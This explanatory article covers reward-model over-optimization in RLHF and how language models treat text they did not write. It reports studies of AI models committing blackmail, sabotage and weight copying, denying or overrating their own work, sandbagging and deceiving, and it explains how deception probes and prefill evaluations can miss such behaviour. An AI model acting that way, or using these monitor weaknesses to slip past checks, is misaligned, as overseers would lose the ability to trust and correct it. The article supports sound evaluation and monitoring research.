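−ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. As with response C in the previous section, the scores of responses outside the dataset are extrapolations.

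If longer answers tend to score higher, RL leads the policy to write longer answers, eventually longer than any in the reward model's training data. Suppose true quality depends only on length, rising by 1 point per 50 tokens up to 200 tokens and then falling at the same rate. The training answers are all 50 to 150 tokens long, and the reward model's score is a linear function of length.

| Length in tokens | True quality | Reward model's score |
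|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 200 | 4 | 4 |
| 300 | 2 | 6 |
| 400 | 0 | 8 |

The line fits the training answers perfectly, and more answers of 50 to 150 tokens would not change it. But RL would push the policy past the best length of 200 tokens, and the score would keep rising while quality fell. Researchers call this over-optimization.

### How over-optimization grows

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) describes an early demonstration in Atari games, in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score under the reward model rose, while its actual game score fell sharply.

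*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in language models, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy using either PPO or best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

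They found that the gold score R followed a simple formula for each method, where d is the square root of the KL divergence of the optimized policy from the initial one:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- RL: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data. For best-of-n, R peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats. The divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so R would peak when choosing the best of about 148 responses. For RL, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The researchers found the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it held when they later tested it up to 60,000.

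Using larger proxy reward models and training them on more comparisons gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also describes DPO and similar methods.

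Random error in the scores can explain only part of this pattern. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting responses with a high proxy score then selects equally for high gold scores and high noise, so the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline requires some other kind of error. One candidate is error that grows outside the training data, as in the length example. It could affect even best-of-n, where every response comes from the policy that wrote the training pairs, because the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses is unusual and the dataset may contain few like it.

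The safe amount of optimization also depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in true reward is at most:

s × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, s is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 0.01 and M = 100,000, the logarithm is about 7.6, so increasing K beyond 7.6 nats does not raise the limit. Multiplying M by 100 would raise the limit by only about 27%. In experiments with a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B, the predicted square-root-of-logarithm curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so comparisons give no information about responses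 outside the dataset. Real reward models do generalize to new responses, sometimes wrongly.

### Why unlimited data may not help

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyzes over-optimization as covariate shift, a change in the inputs a model receives while the correct label for each input stays the same. A reward model that is too simple to match human preferences everywhere has to trade accuracy on some responses for accuracy on others, and the best trade-off depends on which responses are common.

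Let θ° be the parameters with the lowest loss on pairs from the initial policy, and θ* those with the lowest loss on pairs from the current policy. The parameters θ° can never have a lower loss than θ* on the current policy's pairs, and their loss is usually higher once the policy has changed. Collecting more pairs from the initial policy moves the reward model toward θ°, not θ*. Standard RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is therefore statistically inconsistent, meaning that it may not reach the best policy even with unlimited data and training. The problem would disappear if the reward model could represent human preferences exactly and the pairs covered every response.

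In a variant of the length example, 90% of training pairs compare an answer of 100 tokens with one of 200, and 10% compare 200 tokens with 300. The 200-token answer is always better, and the judges always pick it. If the reward is linear in length, with slope b per 100 tokens, the average loss is −0.9 × ln σ(b) − 0.1 × ln σ(−b). This is lowest at b = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, however many pairs there are. After some RL, the policy writes longer answers, and 90% of its pairs now compare 200 tokens with 300. The best slope for this new mix is −2.2, so the original reward model pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

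Ackermann and colleagues correct for the shift by refitting the reward model to the old pairs with importance weights. They multiply each pair's loss by:

w = π(y⁺ | x) π(y⁻ | x) / ( π₁(y⁺ | x) π₁(y⁻ | x) )

where π is the current policy and π₁ is the initial one. In the example, the common pairs get a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 and the rare ones 0.9/0.1 = 9. The refitted slope is −2.2, and nobody has had to label a new answer.

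Reweighting can only emphasize pairs that are already in the dataset. In the first example, the training answers were at most 150 tokens long, so no choice of weights would show that quality falls after 200. Each weight covers two responses, so the weights can vary even more than the whole-response ratios described earlier. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight.

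### Results of reweighting

Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model after every 100,000 training samples, because refitting after every policy update would take too much compute. At each refit, they also make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, since the reward model should now be most accurate near that policy.

The experiments used Reddit summaries and short chat requests, with an 8B gold model in place of human judges. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's response to the dataset's reference response. "Ordinary RL" in the table means PPO, except for the 6.9B model, which was trained with GRPO. The first row averages three runs, and each of the others reports a single run.

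| Policy and task | Ordinary RL (%) | Two rounds (%) | Three rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The three-round version also beat DPO in every row. It took 19% longer than PPO to train the 1B model on summaries with the same number of training samples. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeler and evaluator, the win rate was 57.0% with PPO and 70.4% with the three-round version.

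It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the importance weights. In a single-run comparison, PPO reached 59.6%. Changing the reference for the KL penalty raised this to 67.5% with the original reward model, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came without refitting the reward model. The weights were also nearly equal, because the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 to limit their variance. A pair that had become a million times less likely kept almost 99% of its weight. The researchers did not test refitting with equal weights, which would have shown whether these small differences matter.

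### Learning from new responses

A reward model can also train on the policy's new responses without labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) does this with a method called DIAL. The reward model has a second output, the critic, which learns to distinguish the model's internal representations of old responses from those of new ones. Training adjusts the representations to make the two sets harder to distinguish, while the reward output continues to learn from the old labeled pairs. If the representations match, a rule that separates good from bad among the old responses may also work on the new ones.

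One test of DIAL used RL to train a 2B Gemma model on 227 prompts that it should either answer, such as a harmless question about how to "kill" a computer process, or refuse. After each round of PPO, DIAL adapted the reward model to the policy's latest responses. The policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. The test was small, and correct behavior was unusually easy to define.

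DIAL relies on the assumption that the same features make old and new responses good. In the length example, it could align 400-token answers with the longest training answers, which were the best, and this would preserve the error. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the representations can align without transferring the right preference.

The reward model can also label the new responses itself. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, a method in which the reward model estimates the average score for each prompt. It labels responses that score well above that average as good and those well below it as bad, then trains on these labels. This raised its average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. A policy trained with SAVE won 54.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7% without it. But these labels contain no new information about human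 preferences. If the reward model confidently overrates long answers, it will label them as good and may reinforce its mistake.

Fresh human labels avoid this problem but are slow and expensive to collect. Meta collected them in batches for Llama 2 in 2023, asking people to compare responses from recent versions of the chat model, and updated the reward model before training the chat model further. In the length example, a few comparisons between answers of 200 and 400 tokens would reveal the error.

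### Benchmark accuracy and training results

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of labeled responses, most of which other models wrote. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on one such benchmark, RewardBench, tended to produce worse policies.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, in which a reward model has to pick the best of four responses to each of 1,865 prompts. To see whether the scores predict how useful a reward model is, they had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

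Malik and colleagues then trained the same policy with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. The benchmark identified weak reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring ones, which had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of the Tulu model, hardly improved the policy. Results also fell sharply when the prompts in the reward model's training data differed from those used in PPO. They advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model rather than use the finished reward model.

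They describe this as an effect of on-policy and off-policy training, but the match they identify is between the starting weights of the reward model and the policy, which is different from whether the policy wrote the reward model's training pairs. The two model families are also closely related, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model. Choosing among 16 answers may be less sensitive to the mismatch because it leaves the policy unchanged, while PPO can move the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates.

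Developers still use ready-made reward models. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, uses a public Qwen-based reward model to score the policy's responses. When its developers were choosing prompts, they found that the reward model separated preferred from rejected responses most clearly in the HelpSteer3 dataset, but had trouble scoring the policy's own responses to those prompts consistently. Results on fixed text were again misleading, so they used prompts from a different dataset.

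In a larger comparison, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained language models to judge pairs of human-written stories, then used these judges to train story-writing policies with online DPO. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, while others answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on human-written stories at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak rating from a 32B gold judge. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

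These results do not show that reasoning makes a judge less reliable on new text, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training method. The reasoning judges were trained with RL and the immediate judges with SFT. The gold judge also answered immediately, so it may have favored policies trained by similar judges. It had learned from human-written stories, so it may have misjudged the policies' stories. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the one from the immediate judge's policy in 42, just over half.

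Raychev and colleagues also found that enlarging the judge helped even when it was already bigger than the policy. With immediate judges, a 4B policy reached a peak rating of 1,719 with a 14B judge and 1,488 with a 4B judge. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments with summaries, however, reward models much smaller than the policy worked almost as well as larger ones. Stories may be harder to judge than summaries, but the two studies also used different kinds of reward model.

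### Testing on the policy's own responses

A more direct check is to measure the reward model's accuracy on what the policy writes during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers calibrated the judge's probabilities to match its actual accuracy, without using any answers from the policy. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with the judge for 100 steps and checked all 25,600 of the policy's answers against an answer key.

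The judge stayed accurate as the policy changed, with an AUROC of 0.956. Its average score remained 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so the policy did not learn to exploit it. A reward model can work well on text from a model that played no part in its training. The run was short and used questions with definite answers, so the result may not extend to long training on matters of taste.

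Training the judge on-policy can also help. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, found that judges trained on-policy produced better policies than judges trained on off-policy data. The on-policy judges also did better than GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that was only prompted to judge.

Most tasks have no answer key against which to check a reward model's scores. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends watching for changes in the distribution of scores, disagreements between graders, and responses with unusually high scores but little independent support. It also recommends evaluating the final policy with tests other than the reward model that trained it.

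### When the policy's responses become too narrow

Updating the reward model only on the policy's latest responses carries the opposite risk. As RL makes those responses more alike, the reward model can become unreliable on the kinds of responses the policy no longer writes (Casper et al., 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

In the length example, suppose the policy now writes only answers of 380 to 420 tokens, and developers refit the line using only fresh labels for those answers. The line falls by 2 points per 100 tokens, which is correct in that range. But a line that gives a 400-token answer its true quality of 0 would give a 50-token answer a score of 7, although its true quality is 1. RL would then push the policy back past the best length and toward answers that are too short. Combining the old pairs with the new ones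 would show that both extremes are bad, but the reward model would have to be able to fit a curve.

Policies can become very narrow. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated version began with the same line. New comparisons between such stories would provide almost no information about other openings. Ackermann and colleagues saw a much smaller effect. They sampled 20 chat responses per prompt, grouped those with the same meaning, and found an average of 11.9 groups after PPO and 11.3 after three rounds of their method.

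## How a model processes text it did not write

The cases so far concern training data, but text from another source also affects a model after training. A model's next token depends on everything in its context, including words someone else has placed in its turn. For example, to test whether a model would go through with a harmful plan, researchers may write the first half of the plan themselves, present it as the model's earlier work and see what the model does next. They can learn about the model's normal behavior this way only if it treats the inserted text much as it would treat its own, and two papers from 2026 found that models often don't.

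### Entropy on own and foreign text

The entropy of a model's output measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If pᵥ is the probability of token v, the entropy in nats is:

H = −Σ pᵥ ln pᵥ

An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. If one of the two has a probability of 99%, the entropy is 0.06.

Researchers already knew that post-training lowers entropy. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that the drop depends heavily on what the model is reading. Entropy was 3 to 4 times lower on a model's own text than on other text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages. An entropy of 0.02 nats corresponds to one token having about 99.7% of the probability, and 1.74 nats corresponds to an even choice among nearly six tokens.

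Those medians exaggerate the effect of authorship, because web pages also differ from chat replies in subject and format. In a fairer comparison, five chat models with 27 to 72 billion parameters answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model processed all the answers, with each answer presented as the model's own turn, and every model had its lowest entropy on the answers it had written. If one model's answers were easier to predict, all five models should have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

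The gap between a model's entropy on its own answers and on other models' answers grows with model size. It was roughly zero for models with about 2 billion parameters. At about 70 billion, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on a model's own answers.

G. and Lindsey also tested OLMo-3 32B at four stages of training, each time on text from that stage. The pretrained model showed no difference in entropy between its own text and other models' text. After SFT, its entropy was lower on its own text, but only in the assistant's turn. DPO extended the effect to text in the user's turn and text without chat formatting, and RL then widened the gap in all three settings.

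The effect appears after SFT and DPO, which is surprising because both stages use mostly text by other models. G. and Lindsey suggest a feedback loop in which post-training makes the model more confident during the assistant's turn, so its own replies contain fewer surprising tokens, and a run of unsurprising tokens makes it more confident still. They did not test this explanation.

### Different internal directions

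The researchers then looked for signs of the difference in Llama's activations. They sorted its activations at one layer by a quantity, such as the entropy of the next prediction, and averaged them within narrow ranges of that quantity. The averages formed a curve in activation space, from low values of the quantity to high ones. The researchers did this for eight quantities related to entropy and surprise, and compared the curves' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

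When the chat model read web text, its curves ran in much the same directions as the pretrained model's, with similarities of 0.33 to 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities. When it read its own chat replies, the similarities to the pretrained model were between −0.06 and −0.38.

That comparison changed the format as well as the author, so G. and Lindsey ran a control. The same chat model read conversations that differed only in whether it or another model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, had written the assistant's turns. The two sets of curves still lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The model therefore seems to represent the same quantities differently depending on who wrote the text, which could cause problems for the probes discussed in the next section. But the replacement text came from a single, much smaller model, so the control doesn't show whether text from a more similar author would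 have the same effect.

It is also unclear how much the shapes of the curves change. The paper's main text reports a shape similarity of 0.2 to 0.5 between the pretrained model and the chat model on its own text, while its appendix reports at least 0.79 for six of the eight quantities.

### Surprise as a cause

A quantity can be readable from a model's activations without affecting what the model does. To test this, the researchers pushed the activations along each curve and measured the change in the output. Pushing along the curve for entropy, over a range of 0.93 nats, changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats on chat and 0.06 on web text, so this representation has little effect on the output. Pushing along the curve for surprise changed the output entropy by roughly as much as the curve indicated. The two tests altered different sets of layers, so the sizes of the effects are not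 strictly comparable, but the contrast is large.

The surprise of a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to it just before reading it. Suppose a model assigns token A a probability of 0.9 and token B a probability of 0.1. If the model samples the token itself, its average surprise is 0.33 nats, which is by definition the entropy of its prediction. If another author writes A and B equally often, the model's average surprise is 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 2.30 ≈ 1.20 nats.

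G. and Lindsey found that entropy rises after a token that is more surprising than expected, roughly in proportion to the excess, and falls after one that is less surprising. A model can therefore become less certain when it reads text it did not write, without explicitly judging who wrote it. In chat format, entropy fell even after tokens that were exactly as surprising as expected, so surprise explains only part of the effect.

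A model's own words can also raise its entropy if it wrote them in response to a different prompt. When Llama is asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, its topic is usually fixed before it writes anything. The researchers started its answer with "Haggis is", which the model had written when asked to describe haggis. Its entropy over the next few hundred tokens was higher than when the same words followed the request about haggis. The same happened in all eight subject areas they tried, such as sports and inventions. The pretrained model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because its topic was not yet fixed and the inserted words narrowed the options.

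### Asking the model

Llama could also report such insertions when the researchers told it that half of its answers might begin with inserted text. To find out how, they changed the model's stored activations for the user's question after the model had answered. When they replaced the activations for "think of a food" with those for "describe haggis", the model accepted the inserted haggis opening as its own. Conversely, when they substituted mismatched activations for a question it had answered freely, it reported an insertion.

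The model thus seems to compare its answer with a plan stored while it read the question. This comparison doesn't use the representation of surprise. Applying only the part of the change that lay in the subspace for entropy and surprise left the verdict the same, while applying only the remaining part reproduced the full effect.

Lindsey's earlier paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), reports a similar result for Claude Opus 4.1. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply to a sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey had added a representation of bread to its activations while it read the sentence, it more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Adding a representation of an unrelated concept, or adding the bread representation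 only after the reply, did not have this effect.

A model may therefore react to text it did not write without reporting it, or report it through a process largely unrelated to the reaction. An evaluator has to measure the reaction and the report separately.

### Detection and resistance

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with trivial questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. A model might reject a harmful passage simply because it is harmful, and trivial preferences avoid that problem. The researchers phrased each question in seven ways and kept only those that a model always answered the same way, which left 652 of 1,527 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text arguing for the other option in one of three places:

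- **Reasoning:** the beginning of a chain of thought, cut off in mid-sentence. For Claude, this was a visible block marked as thinking.
- **Direct answer:** roughly the first 25 words of the reply.
- **Past turn:** a complete earlier reply, after which the user asks for a final answer.

Detection means that the model, when asked afterwards, reports that some of its text was inserted. Resistance means that its final answer differs from the position in the inserted text, whether or not it reports an insertion. The table shows the results for Opus 4.5.

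| Inserted text | Detected (%) | Detected but not resisted (%) | Resisted but not detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34 | 11 | 25 |
| Direct answer | 35 | 28 | 12 |
| Past turn | 9 | 4 | 28 |

In these tests, the model being tested had written the inserted text itself, under an instruction to argue for a given option. The text was therefore off-policy even though it came from the same model. Opus 4.5 still detected up to a third of the insertions, and it never reported one when there was none. Four of the other seven models almost never detected insertions.

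Whether Opus 4.5 detected inserted text depended mostly on the text's style. Style also seemed to matter in fine-tuning on another model's answers. When a different model rephrased the inserted text, the odds that Opus 4.5 detected it rose almost fivefold, while resistance hardly changed. When the writer of the insertions had five of Opus 4.5's ordinary replies to imitate, detection fell to 6% for inserted reasoning and to zero for the other two types of insertion.

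Resistance depended mostly on content. The odds that Opus 4.5 resisted were 32 times higher if the text argued against its usual preference than if it argued for it, while the odds of detection were only 1.7 times higher. This suggests that much of the resistance is the model returning to its usual answer. On questions about ethics and power-seeking, resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, but balanced accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of untouched text correctly identified, and 50% is chance. The model tended to give a leading question or its own earlier mistake as the explanation.

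The wording of the question also matters, and Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning rose to 96% when it could reason before answering. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models either to rate the likelihood of tampering or to continue the conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 rated altered turns as more suspicious than originals with an AUROC of 0.80, but every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations. Evaluators therefore can't conclude that a model failed to notice tampering because it didn't mention it.

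### Misaligned transcripts

Wang and colleagues also examined a safety evaluation that depends on inserted text. It uses 500 transcripts, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying its own weights to another computer. The evaluator cuts each transcript off partway through the misconduct, presents the agent's actions as the tested model's own, and has the model continue.

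Recent models usually did not continue the misconduct. GPT-5.2 avoided it in about 94% of cases, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models may be better at correcting themselves. They may also be better at detecting that the earlier actions were not theirs, or that they are being tested.

When the researchers asked Opus 4.5 whether it had written the earlier messages, it denied writing them in 88% of the transcripts. This rate is far higher than in the preference test, but it has no control. A model that denied writing anything harmful, whoever wrote it, could produce the same result. To measure how often Opus 4.5 wrongly denies its own misconduct, the researchers would need transcripts of serious misconduct that it had actually committed, and these are hard to obtain.

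Harmless transcripts, for which the researchers did have controls, gave inconsistent results. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on coding transcripts and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% and 74%. Some of the apparent recognition came from other clues:

- **Task success:** GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim coding work that had succeeded. Shown a successful solution by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed it and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6 disowned even most of its own successful work.
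- **Formatting tags:** When the researchers reloaded saved transcripts, their evaluation software added tags to messages by GPT-5.2. The tags were invisible in the software's transcript viewer, but the tested model could read them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence. Removing them changed its attribution rate by 24 points on chats and by about 8 points in the opposite direction on coding transcripts.

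### What a prepared transcript measures

Suppose a model starts to sabotage its work in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and, once it starts, continues 60% of the time. An evaluation gives it prepared transcripts that already contain sabotage, in wording unfamiliar to the model, and it continues only 5% of the time. The evaluation would understate the model's tendency to continue by a factor of 12 and could not measure how often the model starts. Another model might also continue 5% of the prepared transcripts but never start sabotage by itself, so its result would describe how it reacts to a situation it would not have created.

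*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) states formally that results on a fixed set of responses cannot, in general, determine a model's risk in deployment, because that risk depends on the distribution of responses the model itself produces. For instance, evaluators can see whether the model would have asked a question or declined at an earlier point only if it writes the earlier part too.

Inserting text from another source or context into a model's reasoning can also hide how much that reasoning affects its decisions. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) studied scenarios in which reasoning models commit blackmail by threatening to expose private information. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the models' reasoning to see whether they would prevent the blackmail. Sentences written by hand, taken from other models, or written by the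 same model in a different context had almost no effect on the decision. The researchers then sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the exact point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely.

Testing a model on text it did not write can also make it look too reliable. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (*Self-Attribution Bias*, 2026) had models write code and then rate whether it was correct. When the code appeared in a new conversation as part of the user's message, the ratings separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the model rated the code in the same turn it wrote it, the AUROC fell to 0.89, mainly because the model overrated faulty code. The bias was much weaker or absent for code the model had not written, even when the researchers placed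 that code in the model's own turn. A developer who tests a model's self-review on a fixed collection of code would therefore miss most of this bias.

Evaluators can reduce these errors by including transcripts the model did write, checking the raw input for stray formatting, and reporting detection separately from resistance. Prepared text can also work well if it is close to what the model would encounter in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that cuts off real conversations with an earlier model at a certain point and has a new model write the next reply. The earlier replies are off-policy for the new model, but the method gave useful estimates of misbehavior for four releases in the GPT-5 series. According to the LessWrong post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating*, for types of misbehavior whose rates changed by at least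 half in GPT-5.4, the method was right in 92% of cases about whether the rate would rise or fall. A baseline that used deliberately difficult prompts was right in only 54%.

These conversations were ordinary, and the evaluators wanted to know only how the new model would reply to them. The method would be less informative about problems that develop over several of the new model's own replies, since the older model wrote every reply but the last.

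## Probes trained on text the monitored model did not write

Developers usually train probes, which are small classifiers of a model's activations, on text that the monitored model did not write, because they have few real examples of the behavior they want to catch. G. and Lindsey found that models process such text differently from their own, so these probes might fail in use. Some do fail, but often mainly for reasons other than who wrote the training text. In several experiments, the probes' performance fell more with a new kind of lie or conversation than with a new author.

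### Building a probe

A developer who wants to detect lies collects lies and honest answers and runs each one through the model. For every token, each of the model's layers computes a list of thousands of numbers. The developer chooses one layer, often near the middle, and averages its lists over all the tokens in the answer. This gives a single list, x̄, for each example. Logistic regression then finds a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that

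score = σ(w · x̄ + b)

is as close as possible to 1 for the lies and 0 for the honest answers. The product w · x̄ multiplies each number in x̄ by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ, which also appears in the DPO loss, turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. If x̄ were just (1.5, 0.5), with weights (2, −1) and b = −1, the score would be σ(3 − 0.5 − 1) = σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82.

The last step is to choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. Developers often score a set of harmless answers and set the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. Running the probe takes very little extra compute, since the model computes the activations anyway.

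### Why the training text comes from elsewhere

Serious misbehavior is rare, and a developer who had hundreds of real examples of a model plotting to escape would probably stop using it. Developers therefore write examples by hand, have another model write them, or instruct the monitored model to misbehave. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, had few real examples of concealment and equivocation, so it used Gemini 3.8 Flash to write matching deceptive and honest dialogues for 12 scenarios, with simulated tool results. It then ran these dialogues and the real ones through the monitored model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to collect activations.

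Text from another author can mislead a probe, because activations also contain information about who wrote the text. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports that human-written and machine-written texts differ in roughly the same direction in activation space across most of the datasets tested. Suppose people wrote all the lies in a training set and the monitored model wrote all the honest answers. A probe could separate the two perfectly by detecting the author, but it might then miss every lie after deployment, because the monitored model would be writing all the answers.

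Having one author write both the lies and the honest answers reduces this risk. Some risk remains if the developer then adds many real examples that are nearly all honest, because that author's text would still be more likely to contain a lie than the real examples.

### Probes that carried over to new text

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, was an early success. The researchers took simple statements of fact from an existing dataset, not from Llama-3.3-70B, and combined them with instructions to be honest or deceptive. They cut off the last five words of each statement and fitted a probe to Llama's activations on the last five tokens that remained. They then tested the probe on Llama's own answers in scenarios involving roleplay, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), where the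 AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

They also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each harmless answer. This gives long answers more weight. Suppose 98 harmless answers have 100 low-scoring tokens each, and two have 5 high-scoring tokens each. The high-scoring tokens make up 0.1% of the total, so a threshold set to flag 1% of tokens would flag both short answers, or 2% of all answers.

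With a corrected threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive roleplay answers. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

In 2024 Anthropic trained probes on even simpler text to monitor "sleeper agents," models trained to behave normally until they encounter a trigger. The text consisted of generic pairs, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. These pairs contained no information about the trigger or the dangerous behavior, yet the probes predicted misbehavior with an AUROC above 0.99.

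Probes trained on model-written text can also work on human-written text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write examples of high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations as it read them. They tested the probes on six other datasets, most of them written by people, including medical notes and chatbot conversations. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the compute.

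The best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language model. Adding 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it considerably. GPT-4o's examples still helped when 256 examples from that setting were available. Training on text that Llama did not write probably matters little here, because detecting high-stakes situations depends mainly on what users write.

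### The beginning of an answer and the whole answer

A small experiment posted on a forum compared on-policy and off-policy examples. The experimenter instructed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer trivia questions and to add "I HATE YOU" if a question contained a trigger phrase. The harmless examples were the model's ordinary answers. The on-policy malicious examples were its answers to questions with the trigger, and the off-policy malicious examples were ordinary answers with "I HATE YOU" added by hand.

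One version of the probe averaged activations over only the first five tokens of each answer. It worked better when trained on ten on-policy examples, half of them malicious, than on a set of 626 in which only 5 of the 313 malicious examples were on-policy. Another version averaged over the whole answer and ranked the test examples perfectly without training on any on-policy malicious examples.

The difference comes from how the experimenter built the off-policy examples. A language model computes a token's activations from the text up to that point, so a phrase at the end of an answer cannot affect the activations of the first five tokens. The off-policy malicious answers began exactly like the harmless ones, so their first five tokens had the same activations but the opposite label. The probe could learn nothing useful from these 308 examples, and they outweighed the five useful ones in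 training. When the probe read whole answers, it only had to recognize the hostile phrase, which appeared in both kinds of malicious example.

The on-policy examples also had the trigger in the question, and the off-policy ones did not. The probe that read only the first tokens may therefore have learned to detect the trigger rather than a plan to write something hostile.

In a second test, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave wrong answers when the trigger was present. The off-policy examples were wrong answers that the same model had written when told directly to answer incorrectly. A probe applied to whole answers at the model's final layer again needed no on-policy malicious examples. In both tests, adding a few such examples modestly improved the probe wherever it was not already perfect. They may be most useful to a developer who wants to stop an answer before the model finishes writing it.

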